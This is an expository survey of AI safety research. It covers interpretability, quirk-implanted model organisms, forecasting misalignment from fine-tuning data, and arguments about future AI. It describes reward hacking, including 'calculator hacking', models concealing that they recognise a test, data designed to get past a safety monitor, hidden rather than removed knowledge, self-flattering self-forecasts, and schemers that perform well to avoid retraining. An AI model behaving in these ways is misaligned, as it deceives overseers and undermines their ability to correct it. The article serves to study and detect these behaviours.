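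*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also be wrong. The same problem arises in the adding network if one neuron holds p = x + y + z and another holds q = x + y − z. The output is p, so q has no effect on it. A linear map can combine the two neurons into (p + q)/2, which equals x + y, and (p − q)/2, which equals z. With the same two runs as before, swapping (p + q)/2 changes it from 3 to 9, while (p − q)/2 stays at 3. Since p is the sum of these two values, the output becomes 12. The network passes the test for adding x and y first, although it calculates the total in one step.

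One reply to these objections is that a good map should work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or apply it to unseen inputs. Geiger and colleagues also think such questions are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. But the flexible maps that succeeded on random networks were tested on held-out examples, so testing a map on more examples of the same kind isn't enough. Researchers could fit the map on small numbers and test it on large ones, or check whether it scores equally well on an untrained network. Neither check would reveal that neuron q is idle, as its map works for numbers of any size, but deleting q would, because the output would stay the same.

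### The same quirk with different internals

Researchers often test their tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an unusual behaviour, or quirk. Because they know what the quirk is, they can check whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the results depend on how the model acquired its quirk.

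The researchers trained 61 small models, most with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes, or bringing up submarines when the subject was military. They used seven training methods. In six, they trained a finished model further on example conversations, on documents that reflected the quirk, or on pairs of better and worse responses, each with or without unrelated text. In the seventh, which was more realistic, they built the quirk into the preference data from the model's original post-training. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points. They also trained 96 "students" on the responses of models that had been trained or prompted to show a quirk.

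They then tried to identify the quirks from activations on unrelated prompts. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator that did not know the quirk used the oracle's answers to guess it.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Correct identifications with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
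| Quirk worked into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The models within each family would have scored about the same on a behavioural test, but some were several times easier to read than others. The order of the training data made little difference in the one family that Szablewski and colleagues checked. The training method, the source of the data and the base model had large but inconsistent effects. A method that produced readable models for one quirk often failed to do so for another, and diluting the examples with unrelated text sometimes made the quirk easier to find.

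Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves an obvious trace partly because the examples are written in an unnatural style. A student model learns the quirk from responses that otherwise look normal. The tendencies that worry developers usually arise during ordinary training, and may be more like the quirks that were hard to find. So if auditors look inside a commercial model and find nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The most successful tools also compared each model with a version that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a commercial model may not have. Results could differ for larger models and more serious behaviours.

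### From a wanted mechanism back to the data

If training data shape a model's internal structure, it might be possible to start from a desired structure and calculate which data would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, developed a method for doing this. They measure how much some property of the structure would change if a training example had slightly more weight. They call these quantities susceptibilities and collect them in a matrix χ, so that a small change in the data, dh, changes the structure by

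dμ = χ dh.

To find the data for a desired change, they reverse the equation:

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, if any change can.

Suppose we want to increase one property by 1 and reduce another by 1. Each unit of weight added to example A raises the first property by 3 and the second by 1, while each unit added to example B raises the first by 1 and the second by 3. If we add 0.5 to the weight of A and subtract 0.5 from the weight of B, the first property changes by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the second by 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

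Wang and Murfet first tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that detects a repeated phrase and copies whatever followed it last time. When they gave the relevant tokens no weight in training, the circuit hardly formed. When they gave those tokens four times the normal weight, the circuit formed sooner, and models often had three copying heads instead of the usual one or two.

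Their second test is closer to the forecaster's problem, because two different algorithms could score perfectly on the training data. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. A model could check the nesting or only count whether there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data left out strings such as "))((", on which the two methods disagree.

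To influence which solution a network learns, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the network's weights must be set for a solution to work. When two solutions fit n examples equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable under Bayesian theory, by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference between the coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the factor is about 100. This applies to real training only if gradient descent tends to find the solutions that are more probable under Bayesian theory. Wang and Murfet state this bridge principle explicitly, as a hypothesis.

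They trained 100 models on each of three datasets and tested them on the strings that had been left out. A high score indicates that a model learned nesting, and a low score indicates that it learned counting. With the original data, the average accuracy was 31%. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets reduced the average to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned to count. Both algorithms reject such strings, so the labels did not favour either one. The extra strings worked by raising the coefficient for nesting, as the researchers had predicted.

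The opposite intervention raised the average to 49.7%, as the researchers predicted, but through a different mechanism. They had chosen strings that should have raised the coefficient for counting, but the coefficients fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting, possibly because the equation holds only for very small changes in the data. Choosing the strings also required models that already used each algorithm, and nobody has a comparable pair of honest and deceptive large models whose mechanisms are this well understood.

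### The dispute over explaining models from the bottom up

Some critics doubt that studying ever more circuits will explain whole models. In a 2025 essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists do not forecast storms by following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott saw no reason to expect an explanation of a huge network to be both faithful and short enough for a person to grasp. They pointed to years of research with little practical benefit, and recommended starting from patterns across the whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

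This is close to Anderson's argument that knowing the laws of the parts is not enough to reconstruct the whole. The argument is strong against expecting a complete explanation, but weaker against partial ones. Gurnee and colleagues did not need to understand all of Haiku to discover that "@@" would disrupt its line breaks. They do, however, describe a "complexity tax". Their description of the computation in terms of features was accurate, but it had so many pieces that it was needlessly hard to follow until they found the curves.

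Some interpretability researchers have moved towards the critics' position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring the results. Neel Nanda said in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

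Others think the bottom-up approach has better prospects than before. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers, himself included, misread early evidence as showing that neurons are hopelessly tangled. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in the model's size or data, 99% to 100% of them were. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, concludes that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

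*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies mostly on a small fraction of its neurons at any moment. But average loss could rise only slightly even if the model's behaviour changed a lot in some rare situation. Even if every neuron were readable, someone would still have to explain how millions of them act together, which was the critics' main point.

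Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed at a full account of how networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such an account had proved difficult and that the team now prioritises research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team changed its priorities partly because models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes the written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

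*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a model's activations into text. One language model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The two train together, and earn more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting texts indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

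The reward does not directly require the text to be accurate or even readable. The translator is also a capable language model, so it could invent plausible details, much as a flexible alignment map can supply an algorithm that the network never used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. A translation is most useful as a hypothesis that researchers can test with an intervention.

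### What the evidence can support now

Evidence from inside a model is most useful when researchers already know which behaviour they are looking for. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect this signal while a model works. A monitor based on these probes could catch hacks that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Researchers could use it without settling whether the model wants reward, but it may miss a new kind of hack that lacks the signal.

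Comparing a model's internals with those of an earlier version can reveal changes that don't show in its behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also studied "unlearning", a type of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in models trained to forget about cyberattacks. These models did worse on questions about the subject, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A forecaster who saw only the lower scores might wrongly assume that no prompt or further training could bring the knowledge back.

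Similar methods could help settle whether the date-converting assistant hard-codes only as a last resort or always favours the easiest way to pass. Suppose researchers find an internal state that differs between tasks for which the assistant has a general method and tasks for which it does not. They could record that state on a task the assistant can solve, then insert it while the assistant works on a task it would normally hard-code. If the assistant then attempted a general function, hard-coding would look like a last resort. If it still hard-coded, that would favour the other explanation, provided the swap had changed a state the network uses. The researchers would have to repeat the test on any successor, because different training could produce the same habit through a different mechanism.

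## Forecasting behaviour before training and testing the forecast

Researchers usually explain a model's odd behaviour after they have seen it. When GPT-4o recommended violence after training on insecure code, they looked for the cause in the data, a persona and the activations. A forecast made before training is a harder test, because the forecaster cannot adjust it to fit the result. In 2026 several groups made many such forecasts and scored them.

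### Setting up and scoring a forecast

The shop that fine-tunes its assistant to refuse late refunds might want to know whether the training will make the assistant less honest. To get a forecast it can score, the shop has to name the exact model, dataset and training settings. It also has to choose a test, such as 200 questions in which one of four answers deceives the customer, and a threshold, such as a rise of two percentage points in how often the model picks that answer. The forecaster then writes down the probability that the rise will reach the threshold, and the shop trains the model, runs the test and scores the forecast. If the shop set the threshold after seeing the result, it could call the same small rise either a warning or noise.

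A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since something with a 30% probability happens quite often. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the behaviour appeared and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

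AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures only how well a forecaster ranks the cases. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which the behaviour appeared than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A forecast can have a good AUROC and a poor Brier score. Say a forecaster gives 60% and 30% to two datasets that turn out to cause deception, and 40% and 10% to two that do not. The Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.205. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every forecast would leave the AUROC unchanged but raise the Brier score to 0.314, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The ranking is enough for a developer deciding which dataset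 to inspect first, but deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires accurate probabilities.

Other forecasts are about how much a behaviour will change. Researchers often score these with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the predicted changes with the order of the measured ones. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks. A forecaster who orders four traits correctly except for swapping the top two gets 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect order scores 1, even if every predicted change is ten times too large.

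### Forecasting failures from the fine-tuning data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 such questions. Each question is whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will make one of 16 failure modes, such as deception, flattery or resisting shutdown, meaningfully more common. Some datasets have a disguised flaw in one field, such as business advice that flatters the client but would get past an AI safety monitor. Others consist of harmless questions and answers or real post-training data, most with a fixed share of flawed examples mixed in.

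The researchers measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. They sampled every model's answer to each question 20 times before and after training. In one question, a user proposes to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the idea.

Chen and colleagues counted a failure as having emerged only if it passed two tests. First, the rise had to be statistically significant when they compared the same questions before and after training. With 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can be significant, so the rise also had to exceed a minimum size:

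τ = μ + Kσ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes they saw after training the same model on six harmless datasets. They chose K for each model so that harmless training would rarely count as causing a failure. As an example with invented numbers, if harmless training raised deception by an average of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K were 3, only a rise of more than 1.1 points would count as a failure.

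A developer usually has results from older models and wants to know about a new, stronger one. To imitate this, the researchers fitted their forecaster to results from 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets it had not seen. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or about 22%. Someone who answered 22% every time would therefore have a Brier score of about

0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² ≈ 0.172.

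To beat this score, a forecaster has to know something about the particular model, dataset or failure.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 22% | 0.5 | 0.172 |
| The model that will undergo the training | 0.448 | – |
| Best frontier model without extra signals (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 | – |
| Formula that ignores the dataset | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
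| Formula with all four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Frontier models did badly when the researchers showed them 100 training examples, described the model and the failure, and asked how likely the failure was. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65.

The best forecaster uses four signals that are available before training:

- α, how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs;
- γ, how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure;
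- B, the dataset's highest γ score for any of the failures;
- b, how often the model already picks the misaligned answer.

To get γ and B, one AI model samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report, which another model turns into scores. A logistic regression combines the signals, each measured in standard deviations from its average:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

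The forecast is 12% when all four signals are average and rises to 48% when both content scores are one standard deviation above average. The two content scores almost always rise together, and removing γ did not make the forecasts worse, so the negative weight on γ does not mean that a coherent push towards a failure makes it less likely. B correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures a dataset caused, so a dataset that looked bad in one way often made models worse in several ways.

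This formula ordered about four in five pairs correctly, and its Brier score was 22% lower than the constant answer's. A version that used only α and b achieved well over half of that improvement without looking at the dataset, with a score of 0.148. It also ranked cases better than any frontier model that had read 100 examples. Knowing which failures usually emerge evidently helped more than reading the data unaided.

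GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula when it had the same signals, but its probabilities were worse than always answering 22%. This may be partly because the model was not given the exact minimum size for a rise to count, whereas the researchers had fitted the formula to past results that reflected that minimum.

A forecaster can also learn from other models trained on the same data. When the researchers showed three frontier models how weaker models had changed after the same training, the frontier models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first result shown, so even one cheap trial run may be worthwhile.

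These scores are all for multiple-choice answers after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and they may not carry over to open-ended conversation. The researchers used their forecaster to help remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real conversation dataset. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment increased less in models trained on the remaining examples than in models trained on the full set. They then tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI auditor holds long conversations with a model. Measured misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the full data, but the error bars overlapped, so it is unclear whether the filtering helped in these conversations.

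### Why models forecast themselves badly

In the benchmark, models that forecast their own failures did slightly worse than guessing. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may have been worse at forecasting in general.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied an easier task, in which models predict how they already behave. They measured 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine tests of behaviour such as flattery and reward hacking. When they described a type of situation and asked a model how often it would misbehave, its answers correlated at only 0.04 with its actual rates. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and using the other models' average measured behaviour as the prediction gave 0.53.

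The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This could improve the models' predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they behaved before the fine-tuning. A developer should treat a model's forecast of itself as a guess about AI assistants in general, biased in the model's favour.

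### Whether the wording of a value is a good guide

Developers often describe the conduct they want as a list of values, such as honesty or consideration for third parties. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the similarity of two values can predict how training on one will affect the other. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained separate copies of four base models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They used supervised fine-tuning for some copies and preference tuning for others. They then measured how well each copy followed all 66 values in situations where two values called for different actions.

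If a model's score for following a value was a before training on another value and a′ afterwards, the effect was

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) for a rise, or (a′ − a) / a for a fall.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, covers a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, so G is 0.25.

To predict these effects, the researchers represented each value as a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. When a standard text-comparison model produced the lists from written descriptions of the values, the rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.05. The correlation was much higher when the same model used example responses that followed or opposed each value. The best method used the base models' activations on such responses and reached a correlation of 0.45.

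Even an ideal measure of similarity could not reach a correlation of 1 with the effects of training, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might strengthen modesty more than training on modesty strengthens honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest possible score by making a symmetrical version of each table of effects and correlating it with the original. The average correlation was 0.89.

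These results favour forecasting from behaviour and internal mechanism over forecasting from a verbal description of character. Two values that sound unrelated may lead to similar conduct, and an example of that conduct can show a connection that the definitions do not. But descriptions may still help a forecaster who can reason, since the text-comparison model only measures how alike two passages are. The activations reached only about half of the possible score, so much of what determined the effects is still unknown.

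The researchers also trained a Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted text that went against those values into its replies. The more similar the activations for a set's values, the better the model tended to keep to them afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict how well the model kept to them.

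### Measuring spillover

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared a wider range of predictors. They studied 24 traits, including flattery, spitefulness, appetite for risk and claiming to be sentient. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured the spillover onto each of the others. They used three models and four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with an AI judge's score for the trait as the reward. On average, spillover onto another trait was about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait.

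| Predictor of spillover from supervised fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts, with the best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
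| The models' forecasts of themselves | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

The best predictor requires training another model on the same data, but using a system prompt takes much less compute. A developer who plans to train a model to be more cooperative could first use a system prompt to instruct it to be cooperative and see what else changes.

The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits predicted spillover just as well as the system prompt, so many of the changes had little to do with the chosen trait. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. The drift in Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.88 with the difference between that model and its base version, so almost any fine-tuning seemed to undo some of the character that post-training had given it. A developer who sees a model become less caring after training on a trait should therefore check whether training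 on neutral examples has the same effect.

Claude could read the definitions and questions for each test but not the results. Its forecasts were a little better than those based on human psychology, which failed in some important cases. For instance, more cooperative people tend to be more agreeable, but training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests. Training the models to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation in all three. Developers therefore cannot assume that training on a harmless or desirable trait will leave dangerous ones unchanged.

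Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had noticeably different side effects. Spillover from reinforcement learning was easier to predict from the reverse effect, with a correlation of 0.56, and the best predictor was its effect on the other models, at 0.63. The experiment does not establish why the methods differ. One possible reason is that the models learned from their own responses in reinforcement learning but copied responses mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in supervised fine-tuning, so they may have picked up some of Claude's other habits. In an earlier version of the experiment, a Llama model's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote its training data, strongly when one model wrote the data and hardly at all when another did.

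The example responses may account for some of the spillover, because a response that shows cooperation may also be unusually warm or obedient. The researchers also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. They conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from a complete account.

### Forecasting from a model's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast the hidden effects of a dataset without training on it. They ran the original model on each training example, recorded its activations at the last token, and averaged these over the dataset to get h. They then added a multiple of h to the model's activations, a, while it answered test questions:

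a′ = a + αh.

If adding h makes the model name the panda as its favourite animal more often, the forecast is that training on the data will have the same effect. The researchers used datasets that change a model's preferences without appearing to mention them. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could predict the effects of these datasets.

| Preference tested in Qwen3-14B | Before training | Forecast | After training |
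|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. The four forecasts missed by an average of 40.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 46 points by which a forecast of no change would have missed. Fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset also nearly eliminated the preference for New York, so the method may have missed a general effect of fine-tuning, much like the drift that Hunter and colleagues measured.

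Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result as the forecast. Someone who did not know the outcome would have to choose α in advance, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice. With samples of the Reagan data, setting α to 1 or 2 gave forecasts of roughly 15% to 21%, but at 3 the model began to produce nonsense and the forecast dropped. The method used about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on datasets this small took only about half an hour to two hours on one graphics processor, so it may be simpler to train a copy and test it.

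Preference data give a forecaster more information, because each example includes a chosen response and a rejected one. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B that were more active on the chosen responses, and forecast that preference tuning would make them more common in the model's output. They tested the forecasts on Dolci, the open dataset used for Olmo 3. The forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. Forecasts about particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, perhaps because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

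The analysis also showed that some of the chosen responses in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, which suggested that preference tuning would make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. After tuning, the model did refuse fewer of them on standard safety tests. This is better evidence about generalisation than the 90% figure, which came from prompts in the same dataset, but it is only one successful forecast. Preventing problems was also harder than anticipating them. The researchers tried to suppress four narrower behaviours they had found, including flattery in answers about physics, but had a statistically reliable effect on only one, the invention of links to sensitive resources.

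### Testing a finished model on real conversations

Developers can test a trained model directly, but they still have to predict how it will behave with users, whose requests may be quite unlike the tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI developed for this. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. After the new model's release, the researchers used the same grader on real conversations with it to check the forecasts.

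The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction of change correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave, cover only some of the behaviours. On those behaviours, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

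The simulation was less impressive at predicting exact rates. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of these behaviours are far more common than others, so the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat an assumption of no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better than that assumption's. Its advantage was clearer among behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it did better on 8 of 11.

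The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. Since the requests now matched those in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that did not work as they do in the product. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

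Detecting rare behaviour also requires a large sample. A developer needs about 300,000 simulated replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies, and the grader still has to recognise it. Outside researchers, who lack access to private conversations, can use public collections of conversations, which gave weaker but still useful forecasts.

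OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A sample of ordinary conversations will seldom include a determined attacker, and a single simulated reply does not show what a model will do over hours of independent work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used these failures to design new tests.

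### Equal rates of misalignment, different behaviour

An accurate forecast of the overall misalignment rate may still miss what kind of misbehaviour to expect. To find out how much it misses, Domingues and colleagues compared the rate on eight commonly used questions with their separate scores for eight behaviours, across 104 combinations of model and dataset. The rate correlated strongly with the average change in behaviour (rank correlation 0.84).

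The single rate was a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. The researchers scored each change from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. They found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same single rate, and in 68% of these pairs the scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The median of the largest difference in each pair was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they measured the same model twice. Such pairs differed most often on deception. On average across the models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the eight questions but increased discrimination by 0.18.

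The same 13 datasets also affected some models far more than others. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size across the eight models. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been incompetence. Qwen's result may reflect its unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method left a large part of the network unchanged. The researchers trained each combination only once, but differences this large are a good reason to specify both the model and the data in a forecast.

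### Choosing a check for a claim

| Claim | Suitable check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| This dataset will make the model deceptive. | Fine-tune a weaker model on it, and another copy on harmless answers to the same prompts; then forecast and score the result for the intended model. | Deception in long conversations, if the test is multiple choice |
| Training for one trait will strengthen another. | Apply the same training to other models, or start with a system prompt asking for the trait. | Different side effects under another training method |
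| These are the riskiest of our 50 datasets. | Rank all 50, then train on a sample and calculate the AUROC. | Whether the risk is high or low overall |
| Users will see this behaviour less often than before. | Replay recent conversations with the new model and compare the forecast with an assumption of no change. | Attacks, long tasks and faults in the simulated tools |
| These two models are equally safe. | Compare their scores on each behaviour, along with their general ability. | Behaviours outside the test |

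Testing a claim about a model's motives requires an experiment like the one Højmark and colleagues ran on o3's beliefs about its grader, rather than any of these checks. Before testing whether the date-converting assistant seeks reward or follows a habit, researchers could also write down a forecast of how much the rate of hard-coding should change under each explanation.

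## Judging arguments about future AI that start from how AI is trained

Replaying conversations with a new model, or training a cheaper one first, works only for systems that somebody can build today. Some of the most influential arguments in AI safety also start from facts about training, but they concern systems far more capable than people. Nobody can yet check these arguments against how such systems behave, but a reader can list their assumptions and judge how well supported each one is.

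| Argument | Premise about training | Bridge principle | Conclusion about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training selects an AI for its score, as natural selection selected humans for reproduction. | Selection for a result produces a mind that wants things which used to go along with the result, and new options pull the two apart. | A powerful AI will have aims its makers did not choose. |
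| Human text | A model learns by predicting what people write. | A system that represents human values well enough to predict them will act on them. | A powerful AI will have roughly human values. |
| Counting | A huge number of goals would lead to a high score in training, and most of them are bad. | Training is more likely to land on a kind of goal the more goals of that kind there are. | A powerful AI will probably have a bad goal. |

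The argument that training on reward produces models that seek reward has the same parts, but experiments on o3 and Olmo 3 have begun to test it.

### Evolution and contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the first argument in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* summarises the argument: evolution optimised humans purely for reproductive fitness, yet people don't mind wearing condoms.

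Natural selection gave our ancestors a liking for sex and an attachment to children, which usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time. It could not give them a wish to spread their genes, because they did not know that genes existed. Contraception later let people have sex without having children. Learning about evolution did not make people adopt the aim of spreading their genes, and biologists who know what selection favoured still use condoms. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore take little comfort from a model's understanding of what its developers want.

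Evan Hubinger and colleagues had worked out a more exact version in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective may differ from the one used in training. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot's inner objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor well until it discovers that it can get dust faster by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant. In a more worrying case they describe, a mesa-optimizer understands that training will change its objective if it performs badly, and performs well to prevent that. Mallen and Shlegeris call this scheming.

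The human case proves that selection for one thing can produce an intelligent creature that wants another. But we can't tell from a single case how often this happens, and the conclusion in the table is that it *will* happen. That conclusion follows only if training an AI resembles human evolution in whatever respect made our aims differ from reproduction.

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and its good behaviour does not. Human history seems to contain such a moment, because our abilities grew rapidly while our genes hardly changed. Pope's explanation is that what a brain learns over a lifetime is lost when its owner dies, so progress sped up sharply once people could pass on a good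 deal of knowledge through culture. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns, so Pope doesn't expect a similar jump in AI.

His account also changes what condom use implies about AI. If the brain is what learns, an AI's reward corresponds to the pleasure a person feels, not to how many grandchildren they have. On this view, people who enjoy sex or ice cream have learned to pursue what their brains rewarded, which is not a failure of generalisation. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope concludes that the practical lesson is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

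Both points have decent answers. One reader of that essay objected that the advice assumes developers are trying to make a well-behaved AI. Even developers who are trying may not recognise a bad action, and Azarbal and colleagues' model learned to hack from examples in which every rewarded answer was honest. On culture, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, has argued that Pope's reasoning covers systems that learn only while developers are training them. An AI that kept learning for months without supervision would again acquire abilities and aims through a process nobody had designed.

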